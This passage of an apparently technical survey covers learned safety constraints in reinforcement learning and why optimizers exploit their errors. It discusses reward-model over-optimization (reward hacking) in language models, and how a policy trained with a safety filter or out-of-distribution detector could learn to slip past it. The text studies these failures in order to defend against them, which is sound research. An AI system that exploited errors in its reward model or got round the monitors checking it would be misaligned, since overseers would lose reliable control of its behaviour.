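A researcher could sample n routes from a fixed random generator and keep the one with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget. Raising n from 1 to 10,000 would strengthen the optimizer without changing the network. For each n, the researcher would record the chosen route's reward, estimated cost and true cost. Repeating the procedure with the true map would show the highest reward that an optimizer of that strength can safely reach. A second control would pick at random among the routes the network accepts, to measure how often accepted routes are unsafe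 when they aren't selected for high reward.

Suppose one sampled route in 1,000 is an unsafe shortcut that the network accepts and that earns more than any safe route. The probability that the best of n routes is such a shortcut is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This probability is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The estimated cost stays within the budget for every n. Choosing at random among accepted routes keeps the probability close to 0.1% for any n, provided the network accepts most routes. Here the probability does not depend on whether the network's errors are independent, because the network is fixed and only the sampled routes vary.

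The researcher would score the planned routes before a controller tries to follow them and score the executed routes separately, so that control errors are not mistaken for exploitation. The test would also need many independently trained networks, since a single one may happen to have no gap that the optimizer can exploit. Reporting results for several thresholds would show whether a slightly stricter threshold removes the shortcuts or only makes the optimizer search longer for them.

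A reinforcement learning version could vary training time instead of n. All policies would start from the same imitation of the expert, train against the same frozen network, and be measured at regular intervals. If violations come mainly from poor control, they should become rarer as the policy improves. If they come from exploitation, the estimated cost should stay within the budget while the true cost rises and the reward exceeds the best safe return.

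## Uncertainty penalties and ensembles

A constraint network's score does not show how much evidence supports it. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove, can help show this. Some researchers use such estimates to fit a better constraint, for example by generating extra training data. Others use them to steer the policy by penalizing uncertain states. Only the penalty gives the policy a reason to avoid unsafe regions that the constraint still labels safe after training.

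### Raising the cost of uncertain states

A *pessimistic cost estimate* adds a margin to the estimated cost:

c⁺(s, a) = μ(s, a) + k σ(s, a)

Here μ is the average estimated cost, σ is its standard deviation, which measures epistemic uncertainty, and k is a number the designer chooses. The policy maximizes reward as before, but the budget now applies to c⁺. With k = 0, uncertainty has no effect. As k grows, the policy loses access to more of the uncertain states.

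In the side-door task, cell C had an estimated cost of 0.05, a true cost of 1 and a budget of 0.1. The margin keeps the robot out of C if kσ is greater than 0.05. If σ is 0.1, k = 1 is enough. If σ is 0.01, k has to exceed 5, and if σ is zero, no value of k helps. The method therefore works only if the uncertainty is high where the estimated cost is too low.

The margin also rules out safe states. Suppose a learner assigns a 99% probability to a cell being safe and a 1% probability to it having a cost of 1. The average cost is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so with k = 1 the pessimistic estimate is 0.11, just over the budget. Small margins also add up on long routes. A margin of 0.001 per step adds 1 to the total cost over 1,000 steps.

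Designers can use held-out safe demonstrations to detect when k is too large. If the pessimistic estimate puts these demonstrations over budget, the margin rules out behavior that is known to be safe. Designers can't test in the same way whether k is too small, because that would require examples of unsafe states.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost in a different setting, where the agent starts with a policy known to be safe and switches back to it when the cost so far plus a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost would exceed the budget. But that penalty reflects uncertainty about the dynamics, and a robot can predict exactly where a step into C will take it and still have the wrong cost for C.

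### Posteriors and dropout

Bayesian inference gives the most direct estimate of σ. In the corridor example, the robot would have stayed out of C with an exact posterior, even with k = 0. If all labelings of the cells are equally likely at first, C's average cost after the expert's detour is 0.57, far above the budget. Even if each cell had a 1% prior chance of being unsafe, the chance for C would rise to 34%.

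Exact posteriors are rarely possible for neural networks, so researchers approximate them. One common approximation is dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Repeating this with different selections produces several predictions for the same input. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn these predictions into a measure of epistemic uncertainty called mutual information:

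I = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

Each pₘ is the feasibility that one version of the network predicts for a trajectory. The entropy of that prediction, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1.

Suppose three versions give feasibilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.95. Their average is 0.64, which has an entropy of 0.94 bits, while the three separate entropies average 0.26 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.68 bits. It is zero if all three versions give 0.95. It is also zero if all three give 0.5, because the formula attributes uncertainty that all versions share to randomness rather than to missing data.

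Mutual information measures disagreement between versions of the network, so it is a reasonable indicator of missing data only if the versions disagree where data are missing. Far from the training data, networks with a final sigmoid tend to output scores near 0 or 1. If every version outputs a score near 1 there, the measured uncertainty is close to zero despite the lack of data.

### A direct measurement of the trade-off

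Gaussian processes avoid this problem because their uncertainty grows with distance from the data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives each point a mean and a standard deviation. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) uses one to represent a constraint function g, where a state is safe if g is zero or less.

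They get their data from the optimality of the demonstrations. If the expert could have improved a path by moving it slightly at some point, and neither the dynamics nor another known limit explains why the expert did not, the path must touch the edge of the unsafe region there, so g is zero at that point. The same calculation can often show the direction in which g rises.

The researchers use a standard covariance function in which the correlation between two points at distance d is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. After a single exact observation, the standard deviation at distance d, as a fraction of its original value, is

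√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

This is 10% at a tenth of the length scale, 80% at one length scale and almost 100% at three. But the length scale is fitted to the data, and if the fitted value is too long, the model is overconfident far from the demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues then measured how many states the learned constraint misclassified when they counted a state as safe only if μ + kσ was zero or less. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of states wrongly rated safe, and the second is the percentage wrongly rated unsafe. The last column shows the results for a neural network that they trained on the same data, without a margin.

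| Task | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2.33 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot wiping a cup | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.00, 1.3 | 0.00, 4.7 | 52.7, 0.0 |
| Car on hilly ground | 1.74, 0.42 | 0.32, 58.8 | 0.04, 66.3 | 15.6, 0.0 |
| Quadrotor near two boxes | 3.23, 1.65 | 0.46, 81.1 | 0.14, 87.2 | 10.9, 0.0 |
| Quadrotor near a tree | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.06, 11.1 | 0.00, 37.8 | 23.4, 0.0 |
| Robot arm | 1.40, 0.66 | 0.16, 57.3 | 0.00, 73.5 | 15.0, 0.2 |

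The car had to stay below a certain elevation, which the learner had to work out from nine demonstrations. A margin of one standard deviation (k = 1) cut the share of states wrongly rated safe by about four-fifths, but it also wrongly ruled out more than half of the states. Raising k further wrongly ruled out far fewer additional states, because most of the uncertain ones were already excluded. With no margin (k = 0), many of the states wrongly rated safe were in the middle of obstacles, which safe demonstrations cannot reach.

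Almost all of the neural network's errors were permissive, which Chou and colleagues attribute to a poor fit to the directions in which g rises. The network learned from only about a hundred boundary points and was not trained against rollouts, so these rates may not apply to the constraint networks used in inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

Specifying the constraint's shape helped more than estimating uncertainty. In the task with two boxes, a method with the two-box shape built in missed no unsafe states and ruled out no safe ones. The Gaussian process with k = 2.33 still missed some unsafe states and wrongly ruled out 87% of states.

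For planning, Chou and colleagues replace the state-by-state margin with the probability that all the states on a route are safe, and require it to be at least 90%. This probability accounts for correlations between states. The five plans shown for the car and the six for the quadrotor near the tree all obeyed the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to confirm the 90% figure, because eleven independent plans would all succeed 31% of the time even if each had a 10% risk of failing.

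The 90% figure also assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process. If that were exactly right, the figure would hold even for a route chosen by searching among many, for the same reason that correct Bayesian estimates avoid the optimizer's curse. But safe demonstrations cannot confirm the assumption in places the expert never went.

### Using uncertainty to fit the constraint

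Xu and Liu handle aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, by training a critic to predict the whole distribution of a policy's total future cost and applying the budget to its conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level 0.25, CVaR is the average cost over the worst quarter of outcomes. If a route costs 1 in 5% of trips and nothing otherwise, its average cost is 0.05, but its CVaR is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. A budget of 0.1 would therefore allow the route if applied to average cost but forbid it if applied to CVaR.

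Using CVaR does not correct a false-safe region. Crossing C has an estimated cost of 0.05 on every trip, so its CVaR is also 0.05. Xu and Liu also set the CVaR level to 0.95 on three of their five simulated robots. Under their definition, the CVaR of a non-negative cost at that level is at most about 5% above its average.

To address epistemic uncertainty, the method generates more training data. One generative model learns from the expert's trajectories and another from the current policy's. Each builds new trajectories step by step, favoring actions that tend to lead to the end states of recorded ones. Trajectories from the expert's model are labeled feasible, and those from the policy's model are labeled infeasible. The labels are based on resemblance to recorded trajectories, and no one checks them against the true constraint. If the expert's model produced a shortcut through an unsafe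 cell, training would raise that cell's score and could create a false-safe region.

The training objective also rewards the network for less certain predictions on unfamiliar trajectories. This could make its cost estimates there more pessimistic, since a feasibility of 0.5 means an estimated cost of 0.5, but none of the ablations isolates this effect. Apart from this possible effect, the method does not use epistemic uncertainty to penalize the policy.

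Xu and Liu tested the method on three 7×7 grids in which 1% of moves were random. It broke the true constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of trajectories, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues. Xu and Liu's method also earned more reward before any violation on all three grids.

Errors in the constraint or the policy must have caused most of these violations, because random moves can explain only a small part of them. When Xu and Liu reduced the share of random moves to 0.1%, which would disturb about 2% of 20-move trajectories, the maximum-entropy method still broke the constraint in 36%, 27% and 73% of trajectories, and the new method in 9%, 7% and 38%.

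It is less clear which of those errors the new method reduced. In the maps Xu and Liu compare, the maximum-entropy method forbade extra cells that the new method left open. The generated data therefore corrected a constraint that was too strict, which is the opposite error from a false-safe region. When they gave the Half-Cheetah policies the true constraint in another test, the risk-sensitive solver still helped, so some of the improvement probably comes from better policy training.

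Results on the other robots were uneven:

- On Half-Cheetah, the violation rate was 7% of trajectories, compared with 67% for the maximum-entropy method.
- On a pole-balancing task, it was 52%, compared with 93%.
- On the swimming robot, it was 86%, compared with 90%.
- On the ant, it was 42%, compared with 52%, but two simpler baselines had rates of about 30%.
- On the walking robot, no method broke the constraint.

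Xu and Liu report only the reward earned before a violation, so these results cannot show whether any policy gained by breaking the constraint.

### What a confidence level promises

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian and colleagues, lets the user choose how cautious the constraint should be. A network compares each trajectory with every demonstration and outputs a Beta distribution over the trajectory's feasibility. With a confidence level of 90%, the method uses the distribution's 10% quantile, which the true feasibility should exceed with 90% probability.

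A Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1 has a mean feasibility of 0.90 and a 10% quantile of 0.77. With parameters 90 and 10, which represent more evidence, the mean is the same but the quantile rises to about 0.86. The penalty for uncertainty therefore shrinks as evidence grows, as it does when σ falls in a pessimistic cost estimate.

In tests on a simulated walking robot, the researchers raised the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%. Violations and reward both fell with each increase. At a fixed level of 80%, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 and 300 let the policy earn more reward while violations stayed below 20%.

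At a confidence level of 70%, the share of trajectories that violated the constraint fell below 30% on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a cart that balances a pole. It earns its full reward at any position left of −0.01 but violates the constraint left of −0.015, which leaves a strip 0.005 wide where it can earn full reward without a violation. The simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, 40 times the width of that strip, so violations on this task are weak evidence about the learned constraint.

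However, the confidence level applies to the learned constraint and doesn't limit how often a particular policy violates the true one. Suppose 30 of 100 learned constraints are too loose, and the policies trained on them violate the true constraint in every trajectory, while the other 70 policies never do. The average violation rate is 30%, but someone who deploys one of the 30 bad policies gets a rate of 100%. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a policy will obey the true constraint.

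The quantile also applies to one trajectory at a time, so it gives less protection when a policy can choose among many. At 90% confidence, with 20 attractive unsafe routes and independent errors, the chance of overestimating the feasibility of at least one route is 88%.

All of this assumes that the Beta distributions are accurate. The researchers tested their calibration on 500 simulated trajectories, half of them feasible, and found smaller errors than with the earlier variational method on four of the five robots. But this test averages over ordinary trajectories, so it may miss errors on the unusual ones that an optimizer looks for.

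The method also tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a target reward and collects more demonstrations until the policy reaches it. A policy that exploits a false-safe region earns extra reward, so it could pass this test too early.

### Three networks in the corridor

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. Suppose three constraint networks, trained with different random seeds, have all learned that the corridor is closed. The first assigns a high cost to C, and the other two assign a high cost to B. Their estimated costs for C are 0.97, 0.05 and 0.05.

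The average is 0.36, so C is over the budget of 0.1 even without a margin. Adding one standard deviation gives 0.79, and taking the highest of the three estimates gives 0.97. The robot takes the long way around under any of these rules.

If all three networks instead assign the high cost to B, each estimates 0.05 for C. The average and the highest estimate are then both 0.05 and the standard deviation is zero, so the robot crosses C whatever the value of k.

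If each network picked one of the three cells independently and with equal probability, the chance that none would pick C is (2/3)³, or 30%, for three networks and 1.7% for ten. But the networks share the demonstrations, the training objective and usually the architecture. If any of these favors B, additional networks will tend to pick B too.

The way the estimates are combined matters more in large ensembles. If only one of 19 networks assigns the high cost to C, the average is 0.098, just within the budget. Adding one standard deviation raises it to 0.30, which is over the budget. Taking the highest estimate also means that a single network can exclude a safe cell, and this closed much of the open space in Kim and colleagues' maze. But each of their networks had learned from a different task, so networks trained on the same data would probably agree more.

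Researchers already use ensembles for another part of constrained reinforcement learning, the critics that predict future cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction of four critics, so that a single underestimate cannot make an action look safe. The paper describes this as a heuristic. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the number of critics on a simulated navigation task and reports the most consistent results with five. Its own method did better with eight critics in a more risk-averse setting and worse in a less risk-averse one.

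If all the critics in an ensemble learn from the costs of a single constraint network, they also learn its errors. An ensemble can reveal an error in the constraint only if it contains several constraint networks.

### Over-optimization with reward-model ensembles

No one seems to have published a test in which policies are optimized more and more strongly against an ensemble of frozen constraint networks. The closest evidence comes from language models, where researchers have run this kind of test on learned rewards. A reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers scores the language model's outputs, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score highly.

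Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five much smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the large one, using the same data but different random seeds. They then optimized against the small models while tracking the large model's score.

The result is an over-optimization curve, in which the small model's score keeps rising as optimization gets stronger, while the true reward first rises and then often falls. In one set of tests, the researchers strengthened optimization by picking the highest-scoring answer from larger samples, up to 12,500 answers.

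They combined the five scores Rᵢ in three ways:

- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a multiple of the variance

The second and third rules are reward versions of a pessimistic cost estimate. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, to simulate disagreement between human raters, optimizing the average still led to over-optimization, but the two pessimistic rules prevented it for every n tested. With these noisy labels, the ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 75% over single reward models.

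When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it with almost no loss in performance. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large and noticeably lowered the true reward.

Training on the average of the five reward models pushed the language model toward answers that some of them overrated, and the variance penalty limited this. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold without the penalty, but only by about 20% with it.

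### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how ensembles behave when their models have more or less in common. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

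Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both beat single reward models. But optimization still exploited errors that all the members shared. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality. A chat assistant trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

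These errors correspond to all three corridor networks giving the same estimate for C. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such an error can't be detected from the scores alone. Lowering an answer's true quality and raising every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. In the corridor, all three networks could give C an estimate of 0.05 whether it is safe or unsafe.

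Their formula for partly shared errors shows why adding members brings diminishing returns. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors would. They estimated that four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because the researchers measured errors relative to another model's scores, and any error in those scores looks like one that all four models share.

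In a test on school math problems, five models together picked a correct answer from a set of candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. Their combined scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. With 32 candidates per problem, neither the uncertainty penalty, the lowest score, nor any other method tested for combining the five scores clearly beat the plain average.

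This seems to conflict with the results of Coste and colleagues, but the optimization in this test was much weaker, with at most 32 answers per problem instead of 12,500. The test was also small, with 120 problems, and the language model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse than the other rules they tried, so the best way to combine scores probably depends on the task and on how strong the optimization is.

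Recent work has mostly refined the pessimistic approach. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes uncertainty from ensembles or prompts in policy training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single reward score with a probability distribution and derives an adjusted reward from it for the policy to maximize. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward in an ensemble, but that reward is still too high if every member overrates the same answer.

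Constraint networks may be more prone to shared errors than reward models. A reward model learns from direct comparisons of better and worse answers, while the safe demonstrations used to train a constraint network contain no examples of unsafe behavior. If no rollout has entered a dangerous area either, none of the networks in the ensemble has training data from that area.

The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest making the networks differ early in training. Each constraint network could start from a different policy, so that the rollouts reach different places. Training could also include a search for a network that fits the demonstrations and assigns a high cost to C. Such a network exists in the corridor example, because the demonstrations allow C to be unsafe. Adding it to the ensemble would make the networks disagree about C, where they had wrongly agreed on a low cost, and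 the pessimistic estimate would then rise. The same search would also find networks that forbid safe cells the expert had no reason to enter, making the robot more cautious there too.

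## Out-of-distribution detection and staying close to the demonstrations

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. A policy can also be kept out of false-safe regions by treating unfamiliar places as unsafe, whatever the constraint network's scores. In the side-door task, this could keep the robot out of cell C because the expert never entered it, even if every network rated C as safe.

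The mildest version of this rule uses a detector to raise the cost of inputs that look unlike the data. Stricter methods limit how far the policy's overall behavior may depart from the data, and the strictest confine the policy to mixtures of demonstrated expert behavior. Stricter rules make safety depend less on the constraint network, but they also allow less behavior that was not demonstrated.

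### Measuring familiarity

An input is *out of distribution* if the process that produced the data would rarely or never produce it. A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

One common score is the average distance to the nearest recorded states, which Peng and Billard used to choose training examples. This distance depends on units, so if a designer switches a robot's position from meters to centimeters, differences in position count 100 times as much relative to differences in speed. A density score avoids choosing a distance by using a probability model fitted to the data, and the detector flags inputs with low probability under that model. Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a novelty score.

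What a detector flags also depends on the data it is fitted to. In the corridor example, early rollouts may have crossed all three cells before the network assigned a high cost to B alone. A detector fitted to all of the network's training data would then classify C as in-distribution, and C's estimated cost would stay at 0.05. A detector fitted only to the demonstrations would flag C, but it would also flag every safe cell that the expert had no reason to enter.

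Treating these two kinds of cell alike discards information, and one comparison suggests that the loss matters. Some methods for learning control barrier functions label states as unsafe just because they lie at the edge of the demonstrated region or the expert would be unlikely to move there. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* instead takes its labels from a learned constraint, which reflects where the expert departed from a known controller. In four simulated tasks, its functions outperformed those from two methods that relied on unfamiliarity.

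### What calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction is a standard way to set the threshold. The designer computes a novelty score for each held-out trajectory and picks a threshold that most of the scores don't exceed. With 99 trajectories and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below it.

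This guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses, because the held-out data contain none. A detector that gives every input the same score satisfies the guarantee, since no input exceeds the threshold, but it never flags anything. The limit on false alarms also stops holding once a policy optimizes a new reward, because its trajectories no longer come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

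### Making unfamiliar actions exceed the budget

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) introduced an early method that applied the rule to actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed dataset, without trying out actions. Their dataset included the true cost of every recorded step, so the method did not have to infer a constraint.

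The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Training pushes the codes of recorded actions toward a standard normal distribution, and the detector flags an action whose code departs too far from it. Whenever the policy proposes a flagged action, training raises the action's predicted total cost, Q_c, toward 1.5 times the budget. The predicted total reward, Q_r, then counts future reward only from actions that appear to be within the budget α:

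Q_r(s, a) = r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ α) Q_r(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A flagged action therefore contributes no future reward. This discourages the policy from taking such actions only because rewards in that setting are never negative. In the corridor, where every move loses a point, a value of zero would rank a flagged action above any real route, so a designer would have to use a very low value instead.

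Xu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with a cost for the torque on each joint. Half the data came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. The method kept the cost within the limit and earned more reward than two offline methods combined with Lagrange multipliers. The cost was sometimes lower than necessary because the detector flagged familiar actions as out-of-distribution.

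The method checks actions only in recorded states, so training gives no assurance about what the finished policy will do in other states. With a learned constraint, even the costs of familiar actions would be estimates.

### A safety filter that avoids the unfamiliar

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) also addresses unfamiliar states. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's policy proposes and replaces dangerous ones. The paper's filter relies on a world model, a network trained on camera recordings to predict how a scene will change. The model works with compressed versions of the images, called latent states, and the training data include labels for visible failures.

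The researchers use the model's predictions to calculate a safety value, which measures how close the robot will come to a failure even if it does its best to avoid one. If a proposed action brings this value close to zero or below, a fallback policy takes over and picks the action with the highest predicted safety.

The world model can be badly wrong outside its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that it never enters in the training recordings, and the model's predicted images show it jumping to a safe place. The fallback policy maximizes predicted safety, so it may choose an action because such an error makes the action look safe. This is the same selection effect as in constraint exploitation, except that the policy is optimized for safety instead of reward.

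Seo and colleagues therefore count an unfamiliar transition as a failure. They measure novelty, u, by the disagreement of an ensemble about the next latent state and set a threshold ε by conformal prediction. The new failure margin is

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where ℓ(z) is the original margin in latent state z and κ is a positive scaling constant. A negative margin means failure. Since the safety value looks ahead, the filter can intervene while the robot is still able to stay in familiar territory.

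They first tested this with a simulated car and 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden area. With the calibrated threshold, the resulting filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%. Raising it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, so a moderate error in the permissive direction would have let most of them through.

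In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top block fall off. The table shows the outcomes over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliarity only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both, with density score | 66% | 24% | 10% |
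| Both, with epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both, with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter trained only on successes, which is the closest to learning from safe demonstrations, prevented about a third of the failures. Adding labeled failures to the training data reduced failures further, but the arm still failed in about one in five attempts. The filter whose score also reacts to randomness in the environment had the lowest failure rate, but with it the arm ran out of time in more than a quarter of attempts.

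The researchers also used the filter on a real arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and the tower fell less often with the new filter than with one that accounted only for the labeled failures.

### How a policy can get past a detector

An out-of-distribution detector is another learned function, so optimization can find its errors too. With the detector added, a policy that maximizes reward has to find a route that the constraint network rates as safe and the detector rates as familiar.

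Take the earlier example of 500 attractive unsafe routes, each of which the network wrongly accepts with a probability of 1%. If a detector misses each with a probability of 5% and all the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe route passes both checks is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)⁵⁰⁰,

or 22%, compared with 99% without the detector. This is a large improvement, but with 5,000 such routes the chance rises to 92%.

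The detector may also make the same errors as the constraint network. If an unmarked drop looks like ordinary floor in a robot's camera image, the constraint network may rate it as safe for the same reason that the detector rates it as familiar. In a related failure in the car test by Seo and colleagues, a density score that used only the predicted latent state recognized 56% of unsafe states, because the world model had predicted familiar-looking states for unfamiliar situations. A score that also used the action recognized 87%.

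That test measured how well a detector worked when no policy had been trained to evade it. The policy in the block test wasn't trained to evade the filter either, because the researchers added the filter after training the policy on the task. A policy that kept learning with the filter in place would have an incentive to find whatever the filter misses.

### Scoring states unlike the demonstrations

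*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, published in February 2026, builds the detector directly into the policy's reward. Its method, SafeQIL, has no explicit constraint or budget. A classifier estimates the probability p(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations rather than from the policy's own rollouts, and the reward for a step becomes

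p(s) r(s, a) + (1 − p(s)) log p(s).

In a state with p = 0.9, the policy receives 90% of the task reward and a penalty of about 0.01. With p = 0.01, it receives 1% of the task reward and a penalty of about 4.6. A policy that has strayed still has an incentive to return to familiar states, because the penalty shrinks as soon as it does.

A large enough reward could outweigh these penalties. Three steps at p = 0.01 lose about 14 points, so a bonus of 20 in a familiar state beyond them would still attract the policy. SafeQIL therefore also caps the value of an unfamiliar state, which is the total reward the policy expects from there on. The cap is soft. Training penalizes any value above that of a matched step in the demonstrations, and the penalty grows with the excess. The paper describes the match as the closest demonstrated state, but its published formula selects the least similar one,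 with the lowest cosine similarity.

The classifier can also reduce reward in demonstrated states. If the policy's rollouts visit these states as often as the expert does, p falls to about 0.5 there. A perfect imitator would then lose half its task reward and receive a penalty of 0.35 per step.

For each of four simulated tasks, the researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations that incurred no safety cost. The table gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode. The variational method is by Liu and colleagues, and the last column shows a policy trained without constraints.

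| Task | Human | SafeQIL | Variational | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 11.4, 0 | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 |
| Point robot, circling | 24.3, 0 | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 14.1, 0 | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 |
| Car, pushing an object | 7.5, 0 | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 |

SafeQIL cut the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained policy, but its cost stayed far above the human's. On three of the tasks, it also earned less reward than the human, so its violations there look more like poor control than exploitation. The results also varied widely. In the button task, the standard deviation of the cost across three training runs was 73, larger than the average cost.

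An older method, the maximum-entropy method of Anwar and colleagues, did worse on the goal-reaching task. In one configuration, it earned a reward of 23.2 at a cost of 63. Unconstrained training with the corresponding algorithm earned a reward of 23.6 at a cost of 61, so the learned constraint had almost no effect on the policy.

Ablations on the same task support the penalty on unfamiliar states more clearly than the cap. The cost rose from 34 to 45 without the penalty, but fell slightly, to 29, without the cap, though it varied much more between runs.

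Nearly every method in these experiments tended to get worse as the dataset grew to eight times its original size, even though more demonstrations should make more states familiar and so allow better policies. The researchers suspect that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. They also acknowledge that the classifier may be miscalibrated far from the demonstrations, where the method relies on it most.

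### Limiting how far the policy departs

A method can limit how far the policy as a whole departs from the demonstrations without scoring the novelty of individual states. One measure of this departure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the expert assign to any set of trajectories. The trajectories that violate the true constraint are one such set, so if the expert never violates the constraint and the distance is at most ε, the policy violates it with probability at most ε per episode, however wrong the constraint network is.

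The same limit restricts what the policy can gain. At most a share ε of its episodes can use routes that the expert never takes, even if those routes are safe. With ε = 0.1, the robot could take a newly opened, safe shortcut in at most one episode out of ten, the same limit that applies to crossing C.

Departures in single actions are easier to limit in practice, but they add up over an episode. A policy that departs from the expert in 1% of its steps does so at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes. After a departure, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers.

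Xu and colleagues describe several offline methods of this type. One learns a model of the recorded behavior and allows only small changes to its actions, while others penalize a statistical distance between the policy and the data. These methods work poorly when the data mix safe and unsafe behavior. A policy that stays close to all the data may break the constraint, and removing the unsafe recordings also removes useful high-reward steps. When Xu and colleagues combined a distance limit with a cost budget, the multipliers for the two restrictions rose in turn and outweighed the reward.

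With only safe demonstrations, this conflict disappears, but the distance limit still keeps the policy close to the tasks the experts performed. A small penalty of this kind worked well for Coste and colleagues because their language model was meant to keep doing the same task.

### Mixtures of safe behavior

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes further and allows only behavior whose safety follows from the demonstrations. The experts may pursue different, unknown rewards and need not be optimal, as long as they all obey the same constraints.

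The method, CoCoRL, describes behavior with a list of features f(s, a), such as whether a car is speeding. A policy's *feature expectations* f(π) are its average discounted totals of these features. The central assumption is that every true cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. A policy's expected total cost is then w · f(π).

Take two safe policies and mix them in proportions m and 1 − m. The cost of the mixture is

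m w · f(π₁) + (1 − m) w · f(π₂).

This is an average of two numbers that are both within the budget, so it is also within the budget. The argument holds for any weights, any number of demonstrations and any number of constraints. A policy is therefore safe if its feature expectations lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrated ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Suppose one safe driver speeds for four seconds per trip and never tailgates, and another tailgates for six seconds and never speeds. Without discounting, their feature expectations are (4, 0) and (0, 6). A policy with feature expectations (2, 3) is halfway between them and must be safe, even if its route is unlike either driver's.

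A policy at (3, 3) lies outside the hull. The true rule might be that the speeding time divided by 4 plus the tailgating time divided by 6 must not exceed 1. Both drivers satisfy this rule, but the policy's total is 1.25. Even a policy at (1, 1) is outside, because the hull of two demonstrations is only a line segment. A third driver who neither speeds nor tailgates would extend the hull to a triangle that includes (1, 1).

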